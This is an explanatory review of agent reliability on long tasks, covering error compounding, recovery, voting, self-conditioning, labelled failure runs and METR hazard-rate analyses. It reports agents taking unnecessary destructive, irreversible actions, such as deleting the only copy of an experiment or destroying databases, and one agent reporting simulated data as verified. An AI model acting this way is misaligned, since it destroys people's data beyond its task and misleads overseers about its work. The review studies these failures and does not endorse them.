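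*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen3 30B, did worse on long tasks than compounding errors would predict. It solved 75.8% of short tasks, which implies 33.0% for tasks about four times as long if errors compounded at a constant rate, but it solved only 22.2% of them. The paper attributes the shortfall to agents that persist in an error once they have made it. The shortfall does not look like a general pattern, however, because the ten models tested solved an average of 76.3% of the short tasks and 50.5% of the long ones, while the same calculation predicts only about 34% for the long ones.

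The explanation also has a logical problem. Wang and colleagues give the general rule for steps that are not independent, which replaces p^n with the product of each step's chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded. This product doesn't depend on what an agent does after its first error. If nothing repairs errors, the run has already failed by then, and further errors don't change the outcome. A shortfall like Qwen's must mean either that steps become harder in long tasks even when all earlier steps have succeeded, or that agents repair errors more easily in short tasks than in long ones.

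In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) propose that small inaccuracies build up during long repetitive tasks such as arithmetic. These arise in the model's attention mechanism, which selects the earlier text the model draws on, and a wrong token appears only when their total crosses a threshold. This replaces the idea of separate, all-or-nothing errors. Their formula has two parameters, one for the basic level of noise and one for the number of plausible wrong tokens. It fitted the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 very well on a variety of tasks, with some exceptions.

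### What recovery changes

The assumption that nothing repairs an error is the least realistic of the four. A coding agent that introduces a bug can run the tests, read the error message and fix the bug two steps later. Miranda accepts LeCun's algebra but doubts that it describes a model that works with a hard checker, such as software that verifies proofs, and can go back when the checker rejects a step.

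Wang and colleagues describe a simple model of recovery in which a run is always in one of three states. It is clean, contaminated by an error that may still be repaired, or failed for good. At each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. If c, x and f are the shares of runs in the three states, their values after one more step are

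c′ = (1 − q)c + rx
x′ = qc + (1 − r − b)x
f′ = f + bx

Their example sets q at 3% and b at 5%. These values are illustrative and don't come from real agents. The table shows how the results change with the recovery rate r:

| Recovery rate per step (r) | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps | Steps until half the runs have failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 5% | 44 |
| 5% | 31% | 23% | 63 |
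| 25% | 64% | 58% | 153 |
| 50% | 77% | 73% | 268 |

The 5% in the first row matches the original formula's result for a step success rate of 97%. The agent makes errors at the same rate in every row, so the improvement is due entirely to recovery. A contaminated run fails before it recovers with probability b/(r + b), which is one in six when r is 25%. The long-run failure rate is therefore about 0.5% per step instead of 3%. Without recovery, the agent would have to make errors about one-sixth as often to last as long.

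Recovery in this model slows the exponential decline but does not stop it. As long as b is above zero, every run eventually fails, so LeCun's conclusion still holds in a weaker form. The decline stops only if errors are never fatal. The model then has two states, as in Miranda's proposed alternative, and the share of clean runs levels off at r/(q + r). With q at 3% and r at 25%, an agent would finish in a clean state about 89% of the time, however long the task. Drafting a document is close to this case because the writer can revise any sentence until the end, but work that involves payments or sent emails includes some errors that cannot be undone.

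Real agents sometimes recover from a mistake, which is impossible under p^n. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), 69.5% of runs with a first mistake never recovered to solve the task, but the rest did. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) uses recorded runs to fit an absorbing Markov chain, a model of the same family, and estimate how likely an agent is to reach success before failure.

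### Voting on every step

Engineers of conventional systems have long dealt with unreliable parts by using several of them and comparing the results. An agent's developers can do the same by making three attempts at a step and keeping the majority answer. If each attempt is correct 99% of the time and the attempts are independent, at least two of the three are correct with probability

0.99³ + 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.9997

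This moves the halfway point from 69 steps to about 2,300, so a task 34 times as long becomes feasible at three times the cost.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this approach much further. They used the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Their model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, is small and has no separate reasoning phase. They estimated that models of this kind get roughly one move in a thousand wrong, so an unaided attempt would contain about a thousand errors.

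The group split the task into single moves and gave each one to a fresh model call. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The system kept requesting answers until one had appeared three more times than any other. It also discarded any answer that was very long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. With these rules, the system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

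The mathematics shows why a lead of only three votes is enough. If the correct answer has probability p and competes against a single wrong one, it wins a vote that requires a lead of k with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

At p = 0.999 and a required lead of k = 3 votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so a million-step task succeeds with a probability of 99.9%. Each additional vote of lead reduces errors roughly a thousandfold, so the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Splitting the task finely is just as important. If each call had to produce a long series of moves, two answers would rarely match exactly, and the number of calls needed to reach a decision would grow exponentially with the length of the series.

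The result depends on two properties of the puzzle. Each call needs only the position of the disks and the previous move to apply the strategy, and each step has a single correct answer, so the software can compare votes by exact match. Few office tasks are like this. Two good replies to a customer may have no sentence in common, and the right next step often depends on something the customer wrote an hour earlier. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy themselves, leaving tasks in which the model has to devise one to future work.

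The attempts also mostly did not share their errors. In two independent passes over 10,000 sample moves, no move was wrong both times. If one error in ten in the three-vote example were shared, so that all three attempts gave the same wrong answer, the halfway point would fall from about 2,300 steps to about 560. In the full run, the model did get some moves wrong repeatedly, more than chance would explain, and one move needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers removed some of these repeated errors, and the group thinks this may have been critical.

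Voting does not correct errors that the votes share, as Pushkin and Abbé found with the Checkers Jumping puzzle. They used the same rule of a three-vote lead with o4-mini. At 12 pieces per side, which takes only 168 moves, the system succeeded in 16% of attempts. On the hard moves, the model kept giving the same wrong answer, so more votes only confirmed it. In their own method, when the votes disagree, the model predicts the next eight moves from both the current position and the previous one, and the system votes on the overlapping predictions. This raised success to 56%, at more than four times the cost of simple voting. In a larger puzzle, GPT-5.2 got the hardest move right half the time when it started from that move, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Different models also struggled with different moves, so votes from several models might share fewer errors than repeated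 votes from one.

Sinha and colleagues also found that voting had little effect. They had Google's Gemma3 12B answer many times without reasoning, generating as much text in total as one chain of thought would have taken, and used the majority answer. This helped less than using a larger model, and letting the same model reason helped far more than either. One likely cause is that Gemma usually failed to add two numbers in one turn without reasoning, and a majority vote can't correct a step on which most answers are wrong. Their models also worked from the whole conversation, including earlier mistakes, whereas Meyerson and colleagues started every step from a position already settled by a vote.

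### Using the formula as a baseline

Anyone planning a deployment can use the formula p^N to quickly check claims about accuracy. If a supplier advertises 99% accuracy per step for a 20-step process, that implies about 82% per task, unless the process can catch and repair errors. Wang and colleagues call p^N "only a baseline", because recovery from errors and dependence between steps can make the real figure much higher or lower.

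The formula is most informative when its prediction is wrong. Developers can measure the success rate of each of the 20 steps separately, multiply the rates, and compare the product with the results of complete runs. If the agent completes 90% of tasks instead of the predicted 82%, it is repairing some of its errors, its failures share causes, or the final check overlooks mistakes. If it completes 70%, the steps are harder in combination than alone, and testing them one at a time will not show why.

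Nobody yet has a formula that can predict the result for a new agent and task without this comparison. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, lists as an open question whether dependability over such tasks "admits any general predictive theory at all".

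## What happens in a run after the first mistake

The compounding formula counts a run as failed at its first wrong step, so it leaves out everything the agent does afterwards. Some agents repair the mistake within a step or two, while others build on it until the run ends. Researchers study which happens and why, either by planting mistakes in a model's history and measuring the effect or by labeling every step in records of real runs.

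### Planting wrong answers in the history

Sinha and colleagues gave models one word per turn, and the models had to look up its value and add it to a running total. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the conversation went on. Models have more trouble using long conversations, whatever they contain, and these conversations were also filling up with the models' own wrong totals. Both happen at once in an ordinary run, so it can't show how much each one lowers accuracy.

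The group separated the effect of earlier errors from the effect of history length by writing the history itself. It replaced the model's earlier answers with new ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. All the histories were equally long, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the errors.

Models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors, and accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call the effect of the wrong answers self-conditioning. Three very large models that answer without reasoning (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history, so size had largely solved the problem of length. But they still made more mistakes when the history contained more of them. This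 may be because language models learn to continue a text in the most plausible way, and another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a page of wrong sums.

With reasoning switched on, earlier mistakes did not make Qwen3 models less accurate. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had rewarded them for correct results rather than likely continuations. Another is that the setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models approached each turn afresh. Asking models without this training to write out a chain of thought did not remove the effect of earlier mistakes. Deleting all but the most recent turns reduced it, but that works only on tasks that don't depend on the deleted turns.

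A model can resist self-conditioning without recovering from its mistake. The score for a turn depends on whether the total changed by the right amount, not on whether the total was right. If the total is 40 too high after turn 12 and the model adds every later value correctly, the model scores 100% from turn 13 onwards but still finishes with a total that is 40 too high.

Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single reply. Without it, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six values at once with 80% accuracy. Among the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100, Grok 4 could add 384, Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. These results are from 2025, and the developers have since replaced these models.

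### Where reasoning protects less

The test of reasoning models covered only the Qwen3 family, on a task where every step was easy. The difficulty of the steps matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) tested Qwen3 models of the same sizes on a counter that goes up by one each turn, and the models kept count over lengths at which they fail at the running sum.

Harder problems gave a less reassuring result for reasoning models. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 of them questions from mathematics contests, science, programming and puzzles. The group chose questions that good open models sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. It then put a wrong solution to the same question in the prompt and told the model to check this draft before writing its own. The table shows average accuracy over the four mathematics contests for five of the models:

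| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% |

Qwen3 models ignored a completely wrong history in the running-sum test, but here Qwen3-32B lost 16 points from a single wrong draft. This is probably because a wrong total is only a number, which the model can add to without checking where it came from, while a wrong draft is a worked argument about the question the model has to answer.

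Labeling the draft as wrong did not restore accuracy on most of the tasks. Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of answers in the Game of 24, where players combine four numbers to make 24. The models' answers were more similar to a wrong draft when the models had seen that draft than when they had not. The models wrote new solutions but kept part of the failed approach.

The small losses for GPT-5 and Gemini may not mean that these models are much more resistant. The questions were selected to be borderline for open models, and GPT-5 solved 86% of them without a draft. A fair comparison would need questions that are borderline for GPT-5.

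After a failure, starting again is better than revising for a model like GPT-OSS-20B. When it repeatedly revised its own latest answer, its accuracy fell from round to round, whereas majority voting among independent attempts improved its accuracy.

A model can still reach the right answer after an error enters its reasoning. In an experiment reported in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), researchers inserted an error partway through a model's reasoning and let the model continue. The model carried the error through to a wrong answer in 28% of cases and openly corrected it in 27%. In the other 45%, it reached the right answer without mentioning the error. A judge model classified the cases to produce these figures, and a simpler set of rules put the share of wrong answers at 43%.

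These results also may not apply to natural mistakes, because a model may respond differently to its own mistakes than to someone else's. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes an attempt to teach models to correct themselves by training them on planted errors. The models learned to fix the planted errors but not the ones they made themselves, although the two sets looked alike overall.

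### A step-by-step record of 2,518 runs

The largest source on natural mistakes is *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, by Rahman and colleagues (September 2026). They collected 2,518 agent runs: 1,851 on tasks in a command-line terminal, 565 on software repairs and 102 on biological data analysis. Some runs took as many as 200 steps.

Human annotators looked for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if it was an actual decision, was wrong given what the agent knew at that point, and led away from any route to a solution. Two people annotated each run independently. Their agreement on which step was the first mistake was 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

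A language model then sorted 6,967 mistakes by type. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of all mistakes, the largest share, but only 24% of first mistakes. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes. For example, an agent that wrongly assumes a program is installed may produce ten rejected commands in a row, and someone counting log entries would blame the commands rather than the assumption.

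After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs, they never acknowledged in their reasoning that anything had gone wrong. Without an error message, they caught the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Not every failure fits this picture, as the counts behind these percentages show:

| | Solved | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators found a first mistake | 343 | 779 |
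| Annotators found no first mistake | 808 | 588 |

The 588 runs in the bottom right make up 43% of all failures. Rahman and colleagues describe these failures as building up gradually, without a single turning point. The figures on noticing and recovery do not cover these runs.

Mistakes also came in clusters. A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. In software repair, the error rate was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In the terminal tasks, it was 5.3% after a correct step and 58.1% after a wrong one.

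Even so, the clusters were short. The same percentages imply an average of 1.7 consecutive wrong steps in software repair and 2.4 in the terminal tasks. The agent then returned to steps that were sensible in themselves, but often without having undone the damage. This helps explain why about 84% of the failed runs in these two fields ended on a step that the annotators had labeled correct. Someone who looked only at the end of such a run would miss the earlier mistakes.

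### Why feedback decides recovery

After a first mistake, agents solved 72% of the software tasks but only 19% of the terminal tasks. The overall recovery rate of 30.5% is closer to the terminal figure because terminal tasks supplied about three quarters of the runs with a first mistake.

Software agents recovered more often than terminal agents, even though their own reasoning missed the error 76% of the time and terminal agents usually noticed it. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to the tests that come with software tasks. A failing test reveals the mistake even if the agent never suspected one, and a passing test confirms the repair. A terminal agent that notices its mistake often has no comparable way to check whether its fix worked. Noticing made almost no difference for terminal agents, which recovered in 18% of the runs where they noticed the mistake and 16% of the runs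 where they didn't.

The terminal tasks may have been harder, which would lower the recovery rate whatever the feedback. The published percentages allow a rough check. In runs where annotators found no first mistake, agents solved about 78% of the software tasks but only about half of the terminal tasks, so difficulty is part of the explanation. But in runs with a mistake, the success rate was much lower for terminal tasks, at 19%, and only slightly lower for software tasks, at 72%. This is what one would expect if tests helped agents recover from their mistakes. It isn't proof, because the two sets of tasks differ in more than their feedback, and Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery findings as "directional".

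They also conclude that the choice of harness doesn't determine whether an agent recovers, but the evidence for this is weaker because the harnesses did not all run the same tasks. An experiment with small models suggests that at least one detail of the harness matters. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that these models tend to repeat a tool call that has just failed. Rewording the error message made almost no difference. But when the message repeated the failed call, as Python's error reports do by default, the models became about twice as likely to try the same call again. The tendency grew much stronger after a second failure. A small model may copy the text of an error message instead of using the information in it.

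### Damage in runs that passed

A run can solve its task after a mistake and still leave damage behind. In one run, the agent was building a project when the disk filled up. It made room by deleting the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The grader checked the project and passed it.

Rahman and colleagues had judge models search all the runs for unsafe actions, and the main judge found 65. The most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. None of the 65 actions was necessary for the task, three quarters were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. More than half occurred in steps that the annotators had labeled correct, because a step can advance the task while doing harm elsewhere.

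Between 3 and 14 of the 1,151 solved runs (roughly 0.3% to 1.2%) contained an irreversible destructive action, depending on the judge. The range is wide because two judges disagreed about a handful of cases, so it does not support a precise rate.

### Evidence that agents did not use

A mistake can go uncorrected even when the agent has the information to fix it. In one run, an agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner". Wang and colleagues found evidence of the problem in two later observations, but the agent did not act on either.

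Only two of the agent's 98 actions, renaming the account and sending the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. Resetting the agent to an earlier point would have removed its false information that Turner had received the question, but would have left the account with the wrong name. Recovery in this case requires correcting both the agent's information and the company's records.

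Wang and colleagues (November 2026) studied 95 failed runs from two public collections. In most of them, teams of agents were answering research questions. In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run. The most common faults were wrong decisions despite adequate information (42%) and invented facts or results (26%).

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents left this evidence unused in 60 of those 68 runs (88%). In 41 of the 60, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it. In the other 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One such agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

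An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the same false assumption, so the problem came back in another form.

The 88% comes from a sample of only failed runs. It leaves out runs in which an agent read the evidence, corrected itself and succeeded, so it doesn't measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general.

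The annotator was also a language model, Anthropic's Claude, and no human has yet checked a sample of its records. The best available check compares them with older human labels for 88 of the runs. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59% of those runs. Where the two differed, Claude usually chose an earlier step, which is reasonable because it marked where the error entered, while the human annotators marked the step that decided the outcome.

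Some of the failures started outside the agents. In the larger collection, 26 of the 58 runs by one system ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the harness then submitted a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those runs, the agent labeled as at fault in the collection is not the one that was blocked.

### How success falls with the length of the task

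If mistakes accumulate and agents rarely undo them, success should fall as tasks get longer. *Beyond pass@1* tests this on 396 tasks, grouped into four classes by how long a person would need. The ten open models solved an average of 76.3% of tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% of those of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% of those of 30 minutes to 2 hours, and 52.1% of longer ones. DeepSeek V3 fell from 92.9% on the shortest tasks to 79.8% on the longest, and Qwen3 30B from 75.8% to 34.3%.

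The kind of task mattered as much as its length. The next table gives the average score when agents get partial credit for each part they complete, with 1 for a complete solution:

| Kind of task | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 120 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Documents | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

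Scores on document tasks hardly fell. One reason is that human time is a poor measure of how much an agent has to do. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25.

*Beyond pass@1* claims that agents persist in their errors, and cites as evidence runs that ended before the agent had completed even the first part of the task. For the model GLM-4.5 Air, the share of such runs rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. But the long tasks could equally have been harder from the start. An agent that fails on the first part has had less time for earlier mistakes to affect it than one that fails on the fifth.

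Agents may succeed less often on longer tasks because there are more stages, because the stages are harder, or because earlier work makes later stages harder. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, separate these possible causes. They predict the success rate on the full task from separate tests of its stages, then take the logarithm of the ratio of the predicted rate to the actual one. If an agent completes each of ten stages 95% of the time, it should finish about 60% of full tasks. If it finishes only 45%, the result is ln(0.60/0.45), or about 0.29. A positive result means that something besides the number of stages is lowering success, but it doesn't identify the cause. The decline in *Beyond pass@1* can't be broken down this way, because its short tasks are not stages of its long ones.

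Giving agents a notepad lowered scores on tasks over 30 minutes for six of the ten models and made little difference for the other four. According to the paper, the causes were the extra calls and the space the notes took up.

### Whether one mistake causes the next

Reasoning models were unaffected by their own wrong answers in the running-sum test, yet mistakes cluster strongly in real runs. Both findings can hold, because mistakes can cluster without one causing another. Suppose that one run in twenty involves a task so hard that the agent gets half its steps wrong, and that in all other runs it gets 1% wrong. Within each run, errors are independent, so no mistake causes another. If the runs are equally long, the error rate across all of them would still be 2.3% after a correct step and 37% after a wrong one. That ratio of 16 is higher than the one Rahman and colleagues found.

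Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes without self-conditioning. An agent that has edited the wrong file may reason correctly at each later step and still test and document the wrong file. Rahman and colleagues used a judge model to separate fresh mistakes from consequences of earlier ones. The share of fresh mistakes fell from 58% in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, which fits with errors spreading. A second judge agreed fairly well on which mistakes were fresh (0.64, on the same scale as the annotators' 0.73), but both judges inferred causes from the record of a run.

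Some of the clustering may be self-conditioning. The published clustering figures for the software and terminal runs combine models with and without reasoning, including Kimi K2, one of the models that made more mistakes in the running-sum test when their history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues also reviewed failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. However, they were looking for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes, and an agent may also do that because it has found no better approach.

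The planted-error experiments can establish a cause because they change only the errors in the history, but their results cover only short, artificial tasks and errors that the model did not make itself. The labeled runs contain natural mistakes on realistic work, but they show only which events occur together. An experiment could combine the two approaches by taking a real run, correcting its first wrong step, and letting the agent continue many times from both the corrected and the uncorrected version. The difference in success rate would be the effect of that mistake. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues reran their agents this way.

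## Whether the risk of failure rises or falls as a task goes on

An agent should be most likely to fail late in a task if mistakes lead to more mistakes. If its main difficulty is working out what to do, the risk should be highest early and fairly low after that. Survival analysis, which studies how long patients live and machines last, measures this risk with the hazard, the chance of failing at the next moment given no failure so far. Suppose an agent starts 100 runs, of which 10 fail in the first hour and 9 of the remaining 90 fail in the second. Fewer runs fail in the second hour, but the hazard is 10% in both.

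Whether the hazard rises or falls during a task matters to anyone who measures an agent on tasks of one length and uses it on tasks of another. If the hazard is constant, each minute can be treated as an independent step with the same chance of failure, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks should complete 98.9% of one-minute tasks. If the hazard starts high and then falls, the agent will do worse, because a one-minute task consists entirely of the risky opening.

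### How METR fits a time horizon

Most of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which an agent succeeds with a stated probability. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon isn't how long an agent can work unattended.

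METR pays experienced professionals to attempt each task and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. If it has no such times, a researcher estimates the length. The suite behind the horizons on its website has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model attempts each task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

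p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve of p against the logarithm of t is S-shaped. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest 50% horizon, 11 hours and 59 minutes, but its 80% horizon was only a little over an hour, according to Alexander Barry's analysis for METR. The newest model listed in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, added in May 2026 with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on this suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) has since updated METR's measurements using a new suite with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth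 of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites reporting by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months.

The horizon estimates are rough. Barry estimates that the choice of tasks often makes them uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Excluding publicly available tasks lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, although the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tested. METR also warns that its testers knew less about the work than an experienced employee would, and that its tasks are tidier than most paid work.

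### From a half-life to a falling hazard

In May 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need to do the task. The task length at which the agent succeeds half the time would then be its half-life, and doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success. An agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks.

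This model predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR had measured horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original data. The ratio of 0.25 was within the margin of error of the prediction. Ord took the fit as a sign that errors compound over many subtasks and that agents are poor at recovering from them.

Human results did not fit a constant hazard. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant hazard would give a success rate of 0.4%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, but also that the pattern might come from combining the results of people of different ability.

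In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change over time:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^k)

S is the chance of getting to time t without failing, and k is the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, with many around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. Ord then gave up the idea that the hazard is constant. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord explains that a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but found it convincing that k was significantly below 1 for every model.

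The choice of curve has little effect near the 50% horizon and a large one far from it. The table compares three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour:

| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.7 | METR's curve, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 19 min | 12 min | 15 min |
| 90% horizon | 9 min | 4 min | 7 min |
| 99% horizon | 52 s | 8.5 s | 36 s |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 6% | 16% | 20% |

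With a falling hazard, the agent does better on tasks much longer than an hour and worse on very short ones. The gap at 99% was even wider in Hamilton's fits to the real data, where the Weibull curve gave a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve did. METR's curve fitted slightly better overall. Ord slightly preferred the Weibull on theoretical grounds but concluded that the data were not enough to choose between the two curves.

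### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

METR's success rates at different task lengths, such as one hour and four hours, come from different tasks rather than shorter and longer versions of the same task, and tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that such data cannot show that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

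Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy, with a constant hazard of 10% per hour, and half are hard, with a constant hazard of 70% per hour. The agent completes 60% of one-hour tasks (the average of 90% and 30%), 45% of two-hour tasks (the average of 81% and 9%) and 38% of three-hour tasks. Treating these rates as one survival curve gives a hazard of 40% in the first hour, 25% in the second and 16% in the third. The calculated hazard falls even though no task becomes safer as the agent works on it, because most of the hard tasks fail in the first hour and three quarters of the remaining tasks are easy.

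The same thing can happen when the hazard rises within every task:

| Hour | Constant hazard (easy / hard) | Apparent hazard | Rising hazard (easy / hard) | Apparent hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% / 70% | 40% | 5% / 70% | 38% |
| 2 | 10% / 70% | 25% | 10% / 75% | 26% |
| 3 | 10% / 70% | 16% | 15% / 80% | 20% |

Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and METR's data suggest that the differences between tasks are large. METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all models, the runs either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of the sets of repeated runs. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives an expected figure of about 60% if the runs were independent.

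Zhao proves a general version of the argument for a model in which tasks differ by a fixed multiplier on their hazard. If the Weibull curve for a whole set of tasks has shape 0.6, the shape within each task can be 0.6 or any higher number. Hamilton's estimates therefore rule out only a hazard that falls faster than the fitted curve. METR's curve has the same limitation when β is at most 1, meaning that the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was roughly a tenth of the 50% horizon, so the hazard within its tasks could be falling, constant or rising.

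### Running the same task twice

Running an agent twice on the same task can distinguish these cases because the task is equally hard both times. In the constant-hazard example, an agent that attempts every one-hour task twice succeeds both times on 45% of them, the average of 81% and 9%. Its success rate on two-hour tasks is also 45%, because two separate hours carry the same risk as two hours in a row.

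In the rising-hazard example, the agent runs each one-hour task twice and succeeds both times on 49.6% of them, but it completes only 46.5% of two-hour tasks. The second hour of a two-hour task is therefore riskier than the first hour of a new run. If the hazard fell over time, the agent would do better on the two-hour tasks than on the pairs of one-hour runs.

Zhao uses this comparison to estimate 1/k, the number of times task length would have to double to lower the success rate as much as requiring two successes does. The value is 1 for a constant hazard, below 1 for a rising hazard, and above 1 for a falling one. For GPT-5 on METR's newer suite, the estimate was 0.46, so requiring two successes had the same effect as making the tasks 38% longer. With a constant hazard, it would have had the same effect as doubling their length.

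Zhao ran this analysis on two public releases of METR's data, in more than 600 combinations of model and method. No 95% interval lay entirely above 1, so the data contain no evidence of a falling hazard. Among models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes, the interval lay entirely below 1 for all five in the older release and nine of ten in the newer one, which suggests a rising hazard. Zhao also cites an anonymous paper under review that found shapes above 1 in METR's data using a different method.

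The finding that the hazard rises is less secure than the finding that there is no evidence it falls. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, the interval lay below 1 for three of the five models in the older release and none of the ten in the newer one. The method also assumes that METR's curve has the right form, that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, and that runs of the same task are independent. If runs started together share a server problem, for example, their outcomes will match more often than they should, which makes the hazard seem to rise. Zhao tried to avoid this by pairing only runs from different batches. The intervals still lay below 1 for all five older-release models, but for only three of the five newer-release models that had enough data.

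Even if all these conditions hold, the estimate describes what happens within a task only if the start of a long task is as hard as a short task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. If the first hour of a four-hour task is harder than a one-hour task, agents will do badly on four-hour tasks even if the hazard never rises while they work.

### Testing whether long tasks start out harder

Results recorded only at the end of a run usually cannot test the prefix assumption, which treats every short task as the opening of a longer one. As long as success falls with task length, a single declining curve can be drawn through the results whether or not the assumption holds. The results contradict it only in unusual cases, such as when agents do better on longer tasks. A proper test needs a checkpoint partway through the run, and tasks that begin identically but differ in length.

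Zhao built such tasks from arithmetic. The model starts with a number, multiplies it by the next entry in one list, adds the next entry in another, and repeats this with the result. A 24-step task is the first 24 steps of a 48-step task. Each of four experiments used 100 new tasks, with eight runs at each length. Zhao fixed the plans and the main analysis code before seeing the results, but did not file them with an outside registry.

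The next table shows how much less often the models got the shared steps right when those steps belonged to the longer task:

| Experiment | Model | Lengths compared | Loss on shared steps (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 points (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication, same settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 points (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, recommended settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 points (8.3 to 17.6) |
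| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 points (5.1 to 14.1) |
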